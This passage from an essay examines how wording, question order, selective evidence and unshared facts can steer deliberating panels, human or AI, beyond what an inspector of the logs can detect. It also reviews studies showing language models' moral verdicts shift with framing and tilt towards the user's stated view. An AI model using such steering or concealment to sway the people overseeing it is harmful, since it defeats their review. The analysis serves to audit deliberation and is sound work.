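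The order in which people hear the arguments may also matter. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, suggests imagining that a person's attachment to a principle grows each time they reach equilibrium on the basis of what they know so far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the argument that only beings who can make agreements have claims has a weight of 1, the argument that every being that can suffer has claims has a weight of 2, and settling on either view adds 2 to a person's attachment to it. Someone who hears both arguments at once chooses the second view, but someone who hears the first alone settles on it with an attachment of 3, and the second argument, though stronger than the first, is then too weak to change their mind.

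Knight reports the reply that people who know about order effects can compensate for them. To do so, they would need some idea of how they would have reacted to a different order, which a record of their actual reflection cannot supply. Gloor, who doubts that there are objective moral facts, thinks there may be no single right endpoint of reflection for some people. Someone who believes in such facts would say that at least one of two conflicting endpoints must be mistaken. On either view, the record of one reflection contains only one endpoint.

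### Changing who counts

The space panel assumed that "later generations" means human beings. Suppose the agents also agree on the rule of choosing the smallest share on the council's list that would meet the basic needs of all later beings who count morally. The council forecasts, in figures invented for this example, that later humans will need 25 per cent of the resources of space, animals 10 per cent and digital minds 40 per cent.

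| Who counts | Share needed | Panel's answer from 10, 30 and 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 25 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Humans and animals | 35 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Humans, animals and digital minds | 75 per cent | No listed share is enough |

The rule, the forecasts and the list are the same in each row, and every inference is valid, so an inspector who tested only the inferences would pass all three logs.

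A strict inspector might notice that "later humans need 25 per cent, so 30 per cent is enough" follows only if nobody else counts, and could ask the panel to state that premise so that readers could dispute it. But if the council's instructions define later generations as later human beings, the argument has no missing premise for the inspector to find.

The premise also limits what the agents can argue about. Conradie and colleagues sort outcomes for each participant much as they sort situations for a question, so that two outcomes count as the same if they differ only in features the participant ignores. To an agent that ignores animals, a future in which a trillion animals live well and one in which they live in misery are the same outcome if humans fare equally well in both. The agent has no reason to prefer either future, so it has no argument to make about the difference.

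Suppose the council notices the problem and asks the panel whether digital minds count. The agents agree that digital minds have a claim on the reserve if and only if both they will be conscious and being conscious is enough for a claim. The agents split into three equal blocs, with opinions like those of the three judges. One bloc accepts only the first condition, another only the second, and the third both.

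If the panel votes on the two conditions first, each passes with two-thirds of the votes, so digital minds have a claim. Humans and digital minds together need 65 per cent, so the panel has to tell the council that its list is too short. If the panel first votes on whether digital minds have a claim, two-thirds say no, and the answer remains 30 per cent. If it then agrees that being conscious is enough to have a claim, it has to conclude that digital minds will not be conscious. A later panel that took this finding from the record as a premise would start from a claim that two-thirds of the first panel's agents rejected.

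## The wording and order of questions

In the vote on digital minds, the order of the questions changed the panel's answer even though no agent changed its mind. Wording and order can also change what people think. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people judge the same choice differently because of how it is worded.

Unlike an omitted issue, a question's wording appears in the log, where an inspector can read it. If the council asked how much to "reserve for later generations", that phrase is in the first entry. But the log doesn't show how the panel would have answered if the council had asked how much to "withhold from everyone now alive", so an inspector who thinks the wording is loaded still can't tell whether it changed the result.

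### One epidemic, two descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

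| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Students | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 152 | 72 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 155 | 22 per cent | 78 per cent |

The two sure options are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the two gambles are also the same. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have given a different answer to the other version. But anyone who saw only one group's answers would have seen a large majority and no sign of a problem.

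Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of their theory, which Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, sets out, the value of a gain of x is x to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth about 38 per cent as much as saving 600, which is better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Losses follow the same curve, so 400 deaths are about 70 per cent as bad as 600, which is worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. (This leaves out the theory's adjustments to the probabilities.)

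Splitting a question in two can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people a pair of choices on the same page. In one, 84 per cent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The most common pair of answers, given by 73 per cent, adds up to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair adds up to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. A log of the separate choices would contain two reasonable decisions but not the combined comparison.

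Later researchers have repeated the disease problem many times. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave it to 6,344 people in 36 groups and found the effect again. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave it to 88,181 people in 47 countries. They found a somewhat stronger effect than the earlier replication, 0.69 standard deviations compared with 0.60, and its size varied a good deal between countries. Kühberger translates an effect of 0.60 into a rise from 36 to 64 per cent.

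The effect is usually smaller than in 1981, when the share choosing the sure option differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. Kühberger reports a gap of 22 points across more than 40 studies. In those studies, 63 per cent chose the sure option when it was worded as lives saved and 41 per cent when it was worded as deaths, so the wording still changed which option the majority chose. A more recent set of experiments, which varied the subject, the numbers and the layout, found an average gap of 26 points.

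Ordinary survey questions have the same weakness. In a 1941 American survey, 62 per cent of respondents said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues repeated this test and found a larger effect than the original. They also replicated an old result about question order, that Americans were more willing to let reporters from a communist country work in the United States after being asked whether that country should admit American reporters. The replication used North Korea as the communist country.

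### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's, even though philosophers spend years learning to separate an argument from its presentation.

Critics could reply that the philosophers had answered quickly or knew little about the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested these replies in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people onto a track where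 it kills one. In the other case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path (Push) or dropping a person into it through a trapdoor (Drop).

The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when participants saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it after Push or Drop. A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so the average judgment of the same act moved from mildly good to slightly bad. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

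Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider how they would respond to other descriptions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but their order effects were no smaller. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held stable views about them beforehand. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. That gap was larger than the one among other philosophers, although the difference could have been due to chance.

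The same participants also answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32 per cent when they described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

The evidence that order changes people's principles as well as their verdicts is weaker. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study did not reproduce this shift, with support at 59 per cent when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. The cases philosophers saw did seem to affect their views on another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is morally different from harming them at a distance. Such shifts would affect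 anyone using reflective equilibrium.

The experiment lasted minutes, and each participant worked alone. A group that argued about the trolley problem for months could discover that the order had influenced it, but only if somebody raised the possibility and the group could work out what it would have thought with a different order.

### When the wording matters less

Framing effects are much weaker in some settings. Kühberger describes an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which the sure option in the disease problem read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger cautions that it is unclear whether this happened because participants read both descriptions or because they saw both numbers.

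Other experiments by Druckman were closer to politics, where people rarely hear only one side. The framing effect shrank or disappeared when participants also heard the opposing frame, received advice from a source they trusted, or discussed the problem with others. Discussion reduced the effect most when it mixed people who had read different versions. This supports deliberation as a remedy for framing, but a panel whose agents all receive the same instructions lacks this mix. If every agent has read only "reserve for later generations", they can discuss the reserve at length without any of them raising the other description.

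Many attempts to sway people by wording have had little or no effect. Kühberger reports that describing a health measure's benefits, rather than the harms of skipping it, has small and often insignificant effects on how people respond. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that a slanted phrase in the council's question changed the panel's answer.

Some researchers think people who respond to the wording are responding sensibly to information. In 2014 David Mandel suggested that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure option is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so it is rational to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this explained their results. Philosophers familiar with the problem would know the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the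 wording affected them no less. Also, when participants answered a second problem of this type with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards those people gave under the first wording, which shouldn't happen if the two wordings simply mean different things.

The argument is stronger for descriptions that emphasise different things. Someone can truthfully describe government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Kühberger cites the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who used the example of Agamemnon. By killing his daughter, Agamemnon both obeys the goddess Artemis and murders his child. Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally value one act differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that it is the same act, because each description points to a different reason.

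"Reserve for later generations" draws attention to a duty to people who do not exist yet, while "withhold from everyone now alive" draws attention to a loss for people who do. If Bermúdez is right, an agent that responds to either phrase has made no error, but it has been given only one of the two reasons. The council's choice of words then has much the same effect as choosing which evidence the agent sees.

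### Language models and moral judgement

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested language models in much the same way in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They ran 48,000 simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer. Half were problems people face in daily life, and half were riskier ones that an AI agent might face. In each conversation, a scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user stated a view. Another model then scored each answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample checked by people, its scores exactly matched theirs 86 per cent of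 the time.

Reversing the order of two reasons switched the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Putting the same reasons into separate messages, instead of one, switched it in 10 to 24 per cent. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one, but when both came in one message, the order made no significant difference to the average score. Agents in a debate receive arguments one after another, as in the separate messages, so a chair who decides who speaks last may have some influence over them.

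The user's stated view had less effect. In the GPT and Gemini models, it moved the average answer 0.04 to 0.13 points towards the user (2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale), though single answers moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude did not shift significantly. Remarks about the weather did not change the models' advice, but relevant facts from the user usually did, so the models were not simply unstable.

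Tennant and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer but ran each conversation with only one random seed. Models can vary between runs even at that setting, so a few of the reversals may be noise. Noise would not explain why the models favoured the latest argument.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the noise and varied the wording more widely. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5) judged who was at fault. Another model rewrote the posts in various ways, and two people checked a sample of 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

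| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three identical runs that did not all agree) | 8.3 per cent |
| A trivial edit, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5 per cent |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8 per cent |
| The same story from a different point of view | 24.3 per cent |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8 per cent |
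| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5 per cent |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0 per cent |

The system prompt is the text a developer gives a model before the user's message. The last three rows rest on only 100 posts for each model. The last row is the least reliable because another model had to sort free-form replies into verdicts, a task on which even two people agreed only 66 per cent of the time. The table still suggests that trivial edits make no more difference than chance, while the narrator's point of view and the way the organisers set up the question matter a great deal.

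Verdicts were least stable in unclear cases, which are mostly what a panel on the future of humanity would deal with. When the posts were rewritten, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts blaming the other party. Longer reasoning did not remove the problem, since four models built to reason at length before answering changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

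Training can reduce one of these weaknesses and leave others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports tests of a model before and after it was trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. Reversing the order of two options changed 14.3 per cent of the model's verdicts on ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6 per cent after it. But the trained model still sided with whoever told the story, whichever side that was, in about 44 per cent of cases. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often, in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2. A developer who showed an inspector only the result for reversed options could make the model look steadier than it was.

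Whether models are more sensitive than people is still unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which describes presenting both orders as standard practice. Models and people may be sensitive to different things. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the two by adding context that might make breaking a rule seem more acceptable. Every type of context moved people towards breaking the rule, but appeals to good consequences moved them least. Most models responded most strongly to those appeals. Human inspectors who look for wording that would sway them may therefore miss the wording that swayed the agents.

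Two paraphrases may differ in meaning, so a changed answer isn't always a fault, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out. The paper avoids this problem by using pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, so the researchers know beforehand how the two answers should relate. The same problem affects some of the rewritten Reddit posts, since a story told in the third person may sound more impartial than a confession. Moving identical instructions from one place to another does not raise it.

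Language models have similar trouble with questions that have checkable answers. Tennant and colleagues cite research in which giving a model the necessary information over several messages, instead of all at once, cut its performance by up to 40 per cent. On such questions a checker can compare the answer with the correct one and find the error without knowing its cause. A moral question may have no agreed answer, so two conflicting replies may be the only sign that something has gone wrong. A log with one wording contains only one of those replies.

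### How far to trust an answer to one wording

With human participants, the size of the majority is a rough guide to whether different wording could have changed the result. If 90 per cent of a citizens' panel supported a reserve, a shift of 22 to 26 points would still leave a clear majority, but a 55 per cent majority could easily have gone the other way. Those figures are averages from choices between a sure thing and a gamble, and other questions may be more or less sensitive to wording. An inspector can at least use them to decide which votes to worry about.

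The size of the majority is much less informative when the voters are copies of one model. Of the four models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when they repeated a question exactly, giving the same verdict all three times in 96 per cent of cases. It was also the most sensitive to the position of the instructions, changing 39 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers moved them to the system prompt. A thousand copies of such a model might vote almost unanimously for 30 per cent, but almost unanimously for 10 per cent if an engineer had put the same instructions somewhere else.

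Reading the arguments may not reveal the effect of wording either. In one of the Reddit posts, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude wrote that he was being "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that he had failed to respect her autonomy. These criticisms are reasonable, and an inspector who saw only that version would have no reason to question them. Tennant and colleagues found that models also adjusted their justifications to suit the user's stated view.

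Small chances of a reversal add up over a long deliberation. Suppose a panel settles 20 questions, and each answer has a 15 per cent chance of reversing if the arguments come in the opposite order. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 answers would survive is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent. In practice the chances would vary between questions, and many reversals would not affect the final conclusion. But if later questions depend on earlier answers, one early reversal could change much of what follows.

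The council could ask the question in both wordings and publish the answers together. With people, it would need two separate groups, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants let their first answer influence their second. With AI agents, it can give each wording to fresh copies that haven't seen the other, and it can test many more wordings in reruns. If both groups choose 30 per cent, the phrase "later generations" probably didn't decide the matter. If they disagree, neither answer should be treated as the panel's view until the agents have considered both wordings together.

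## Which evidence is sought and shown

A council could put its question to a panel in ten different wordings, get the same answer every time, and still have steered the panel by controlling what evidence it saw, even if all of that evidence was true. The council can choose which studies to commission and which results to pass on. It can also divide information among the panel's agents so that they never put it together.

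### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether one person can sway another who reasons perfectly and knows what the first is trying to do. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants only the right verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent, and the judge will convict at 50 per cent or more.

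The prosecutor chooses the investigation, which means deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report the full result, so he cannot lie or hide anything. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in every seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

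| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge uses Bayes' rule to work out the chance that it is right:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The evidence is just strong enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that 70 in 100 are innocent, that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and how often the investigation is wrong.

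She makes no mistake in her reasoning, but the evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. She is right in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent people. She would also have been right in 70 if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. The investigation changed 60 verdicts from acquittal to conviction, and 30 of those convictions were wrong.

The strategy works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt average 30 per cent across all the cases. The prosecutor can choose how they vary from case to case. He loses nothing by lowering her estimate to zero in 40 cases, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and doing so lets him raise it to exactly 50 per cent in the other 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that when the decision-maker has a limited number of choices, someone in the prosecutor's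 position can almost always gain in this way if there is any information they would want to share.

A stricter standard of proof reduces the prosecutor's gain. If the judge convicts only when the chance of guilt reaches t, the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3/t of cases. At a standard of 90 per cent, he can convict about 33 defendants in 100, of whom three or four are innocent. A panel that endorses whatever looks slightly more likely than not is therefore much easier to sway by choosing its evidence than a panel that demands strong evidence.

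Suppose the council wants the space panel to endorse large-scale use of space resources now. The panel's agents think there is a 30 per cent chance that this would be safe for later generations, and will endorse it if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The council orders a forecast that always comes out "safe" if the plan is safe, and three times in seven if it is not. The panel will then endorse the plan 60 per cent of the time. The log will contain an honest forecast, its true error rates and a correct calculation, but not the better forecast that the council could have ordered. An inspector has to know which other forecasts were possible to see the steering.

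The prosecutor's method is hard to use in practice because he must know the judge's starting belief and standard of proof, and be able to tailor the investigation to both. Few human commissioners could do this. A council that uses AI agents could do it more easily, because it can run copies of the panel beforehand to learn what they believe and how much evidence changes their vote.

A commissioner who managed it would leave a faint pattern. Under the best design for the prosecutor, every result against him is conclusive, and every result in his favour is only just strong enough to convict. One such case means nothing, but an inspector who found the same pattern in dozens of studies commissioned by one council would have reason to ask how the council chose them.

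Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest several real settings that resemble their model. Tobacco companies have commissioned outside studies of the health effects of smoking, and can limit how precise those studies are even if they could not easily suppress the results. Leading medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration makes it harder to bury a result or change a design afterwards, but it would not have helped the judge, who already knew both the design and the result and needed a say in which investigation to run.

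### Why silence should give the evidence away

Kamenica and Gentzkow also considered a prosecutor who may withhold the result as long as anything he says is verifiable. If the judge knows which investigation he ran, the possible outcomes are the same as before. He gains nothing by withholding the result, because she can draw conclusions from what he leaves out.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the underlying argument, called unravelling, around 1980. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students who can show or withhold their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only students with 3.8 or more show them.

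1. Employers work out that the silent students average 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8.
2. Every silent student with more than 2.9 now does better by speaking up.
3. Once they have, the remaining silent students average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 speaks up.
4. Each further round halves the gap between 2.0 and the average of those who are still silent, until only the very worst student has nothing to gain from disclosure.

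No rule forces anyone to disclose. The students do so because employers take silence as bad news.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but not misreport them. Because the salesman can always report everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to report is also not too optimistic on average. The buyer's opinion must therefore be right every time, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be.

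Milgrom pointed out that the proof of this result rests on a strong assumption. In effect, the buyer can verify not only each fact but also the statement "I have reported everything I know". An inspector cannot verify that statement from a deliberation record, and so can't assume that a council published every study for fear that the panel would treat any gap as the worst possible news.

### When hiding evidence works

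Unravelling can stop when a sender has nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models why, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model further in 1988. Managers with bad news stay silent, and investors cannot tell them from managers who know nothing. Since the firms of uninformed managers are average on the whole, investors think better of silent firms than they would if all of them were hiding something.

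Applying the formula in Smith's lecture to the students shows how much this can conceal. Suppose some students have no grade average yet, perhaps because they have just changed university, and employers know how many such students there are but not who they are.

| Students with no average to show | Those with an average hide it if it is below | Share of those with an average who hide it |
|---|---|---|
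| None | 2.00 | 0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2.37 | 18 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.62 | 31 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.83 | 41 per cent |

When only one student in 20 has no grade to show, nearly a fifth of the others can conceal theirs. Employers judge silent students correctly on average, but they cannot tell which of them are hiding a grade. If 20 per cent of students have no grade to show, about 55 per cent of the silent students are concealing one, so an employer who assumed the worst of every silent student would be unfair to the other 45 per cent.

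A deliberating panel is in a worse position than these employers. If the council supplies no study of how settling space would affect animals, there may never have been one. The agents usually won't know how common such studies are, so they cannot calculate how suspicious to be. Public registers help when a study exists, because once the panel knows about it, its absence from the briefing needs explaining, but they don't help when nobody commissioned a study.

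Disclosure can also do harm. Smith describes a model, due to Robert Verrecchia, in which publishing hurts a firm, for instance because its competitors learn something. If showing a grade average hurt a student as much as losing 0.1 grade points, everyone below 2.2 would stay silent. A council can cite similar harms, such as revealing state secrets or a supplier's confidential data. Some of these reasons will be genuine, which makes the others easier to believe.

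The reader's attention is limited too. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k facts out of a larger number. The salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. This inference is sound only if the buyer knows roughly how many facts there are. Suppose a council has 40 studies, each as likely to favour its plan as to oppose it, and shows a panel ten that favour it. A panel that thinks these are the only ten will be impressed, since the chance of ten out of ten by luck is 1 in 1,024. A panel that knows there were 40 should be unmoved, because a council with 40 such studies is almost certain to have at least ten favourable ones. Milgrom thought it would be promising to study a seller whose number of facts the buyer cannot verify, but left that to others.

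Readers may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. In theory, players should have disclosed nearly all of it, but they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected the other player to be more trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

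Partial scepticism is not enough to set off the unravelling. In the student example, if employers assumed that a silent student had the average grade of 3.0, every student below 3.0 would hide their grade, and employers would overrate them by half a grade point on average. If employers instead moved their estimate halfway from 3.0 to the silent students' true average, students below 2.67, a third of the total, would still stay silent. Employers would credit them with 2.67, when their true average is 2.33.

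Feedback did the most to correct the players' trust, but a deliberation about humanity's future may provide none. An employer eventually learns the quality of an applicant who withheld information, while people who approve a panel's report on space resources may not find out for centuries what the panel held back.

However, Smith notes that company managers often publish bad news, more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. A council that expects to run many panels, rather than just one, has a similar reason to be open.

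### Facts that the group has but never discusses

Evidence can also go missing when nobody wants to hide it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University in Ohio to meet in groups of four and choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate and had other students rate the facts beforehand. Each candidate had four negative facts, but A had eight positive and four neutral, while B and C each had four positive and eight neutral. A was therefore the best choice given all the facts.

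In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, the researchers divided the facts among the members. In one version, each member read two of A's eight good points and all four of its bad ones. Each also read all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Members received different pieces, so the four together held every fact. In a second version, two members read material that favoured B and two read material that favoured C. The researchers told everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

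| Facts that members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67 per cent | 85 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Part, all tilted towards B | 25 per cent | 20 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Part, tilted towards B for some and C for others | 21 per cent | 17 per cent | 12 per cent |

Across the two split versions, 18 per cent of 38 groups chose A, compared with 83 per cent of the 18 fully informed groups. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because a group can identify the best option, here A, only by pooling what its members know. Where all the members had read material that favoured B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent after discussion.

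Stasser and Titus's explanation has two parts. First, a fact comes up if at least one person remembers and mentions it. If each member has, say, a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30 per cent chance. Second, people remember and mention points that support the candidate they already prefer. Consistent with this account, after the discussion members of the split groups recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had known at the start, but no more of the bad ones.

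The result also depended heavily on members' initial preferences. When three or four members favoured a candidate at the outset, that candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. All seven split groups that chose A happened to begin with at least two members who already favoured it. Stasser and Titus had expected groups divided between B and C to search more thoroughly and discover A's merits, but these groups did no better than groups that leaned towards B. This counts against the idea that giving AI agents opposing briefs is enough to bring out the missing facts, since opponents may argue at length about two options and leave a third unexamined.

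These were students choosing between fictional candidates in a short meeting, and real committees have more at stake and more time. But later experiments point the same way. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone had, but only discussion of facts held by a single member affected the quality of their decisions. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list two causes besides the preference for common information, having too much to remember and recalling it selectively. Better chairing may not be enough, since Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that an AI facilitator got groups to share more but did not significantly change what they chose.

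A transcript of a split group would look sound, with accurate statements about B's strengths, a fair hearing for everyone and a decision that followed from what the members had said. But unlike a question that nobody asked, this omission can be detected from the handouts, because anyone who compared the four members' sheets could count A's eight good points in a few minutes.

If the organisers of an AI panel stored what each agent read as well as what it said, a program could routinely list every fact that appeared in some agent's reading but never came up in the debate. The list would be long and mostly trivial, so the agents or the inspectors would still have to decide which facts mattered. But part of the search for omissions would become a search through existing files.

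### Who writes the briefing

The simplest way to avoid a hidden profile is to give every participant the same full briefing, as Stasser and Titus did with their most successful groups. Whoever writes the briefing then decides what the whole group knows, and any fact they leave out is missing for everyone.

In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them a briefing document, bring them together to discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then survey them again. Before the event, an advisory group with members from different sides of the issue normally reviews the document for balance. These reviewers are much better than ordinary readers at noticing missing evidence, because they know which studies exist and which ones help their own side. They are less likely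 to notice an omission that suits all of them, or one that matters only to people the group does not include. Participants can ask the experts for evidence that is not in the document, but only if they think to ask.

Citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public meets over several weekends and makes recommendations, often leave more of these choices with the state. In Ireland, parliament has set an assembly's topics by resolution, and expert advisers have helped the chair plan the programme. In *Beyond Issue Selection*, Saintraint and Suiter describe a concern that politicians and officials have an incentive to use assemblies to further their own strategic interests. Most discussion of this problem looks at who picked the issue, but the paper also examines control of the agenda at later stages, including how organisers frame the problem. It uses surveys of members of Irish assemblies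 held between 2012 and 2023 to learn how they saw agenda control.

Members can say whether they felt free to speak and whether the speakers seemed one-sided, but they cannot tell whether the briefing left out a study they have never heard of. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that nothing was missing, as was the approval of the groups Plott and Merlob steered.

Public submissions give an inspector more evidence. Irish assemblies have invited them, and they come from people the organisers did not choose. An inspector can check whether each main argument in the submissions appears in the briefing papers and the speakers' presentations. If 100 submissions raise a point that no briefing paper or speaker mentioned, the organisers should have to explain the omission.

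## Experiments with AI systems that run deliberations

Organisers have started to give language models work such as reading the public's submissions so that the submissions can be compared with the briefing papers. Models can also chair a discussion, summarise it, or choose which of the participants' questions go to the experts. All of these jobs affect what a group considers, and researchers have begun to measure how much, mostly by comparing groups with and without an AI system in the role.

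### Dividing money between charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had groups of three divide real donations, worth $7,200 in all, among nine charities. They ran two studies in November 2025, with 879 participants in total. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, each about three different charities. Members stated how they would split the money before and after each discussion, and the group's decision was the average of their final splits. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more weight in the payout.

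The first study (204 people in 68 groups) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group reach consensus on exact percentages. The second study (675 people in 225 groups) used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. A summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out common ground. A principles-based facilitator stepped in when it detected any of six problems, such as one member staying quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Every group went through all three conditions in random order.

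| Second study, averages | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score during discussion (scale of 0 to 100) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in members' message counts | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
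| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

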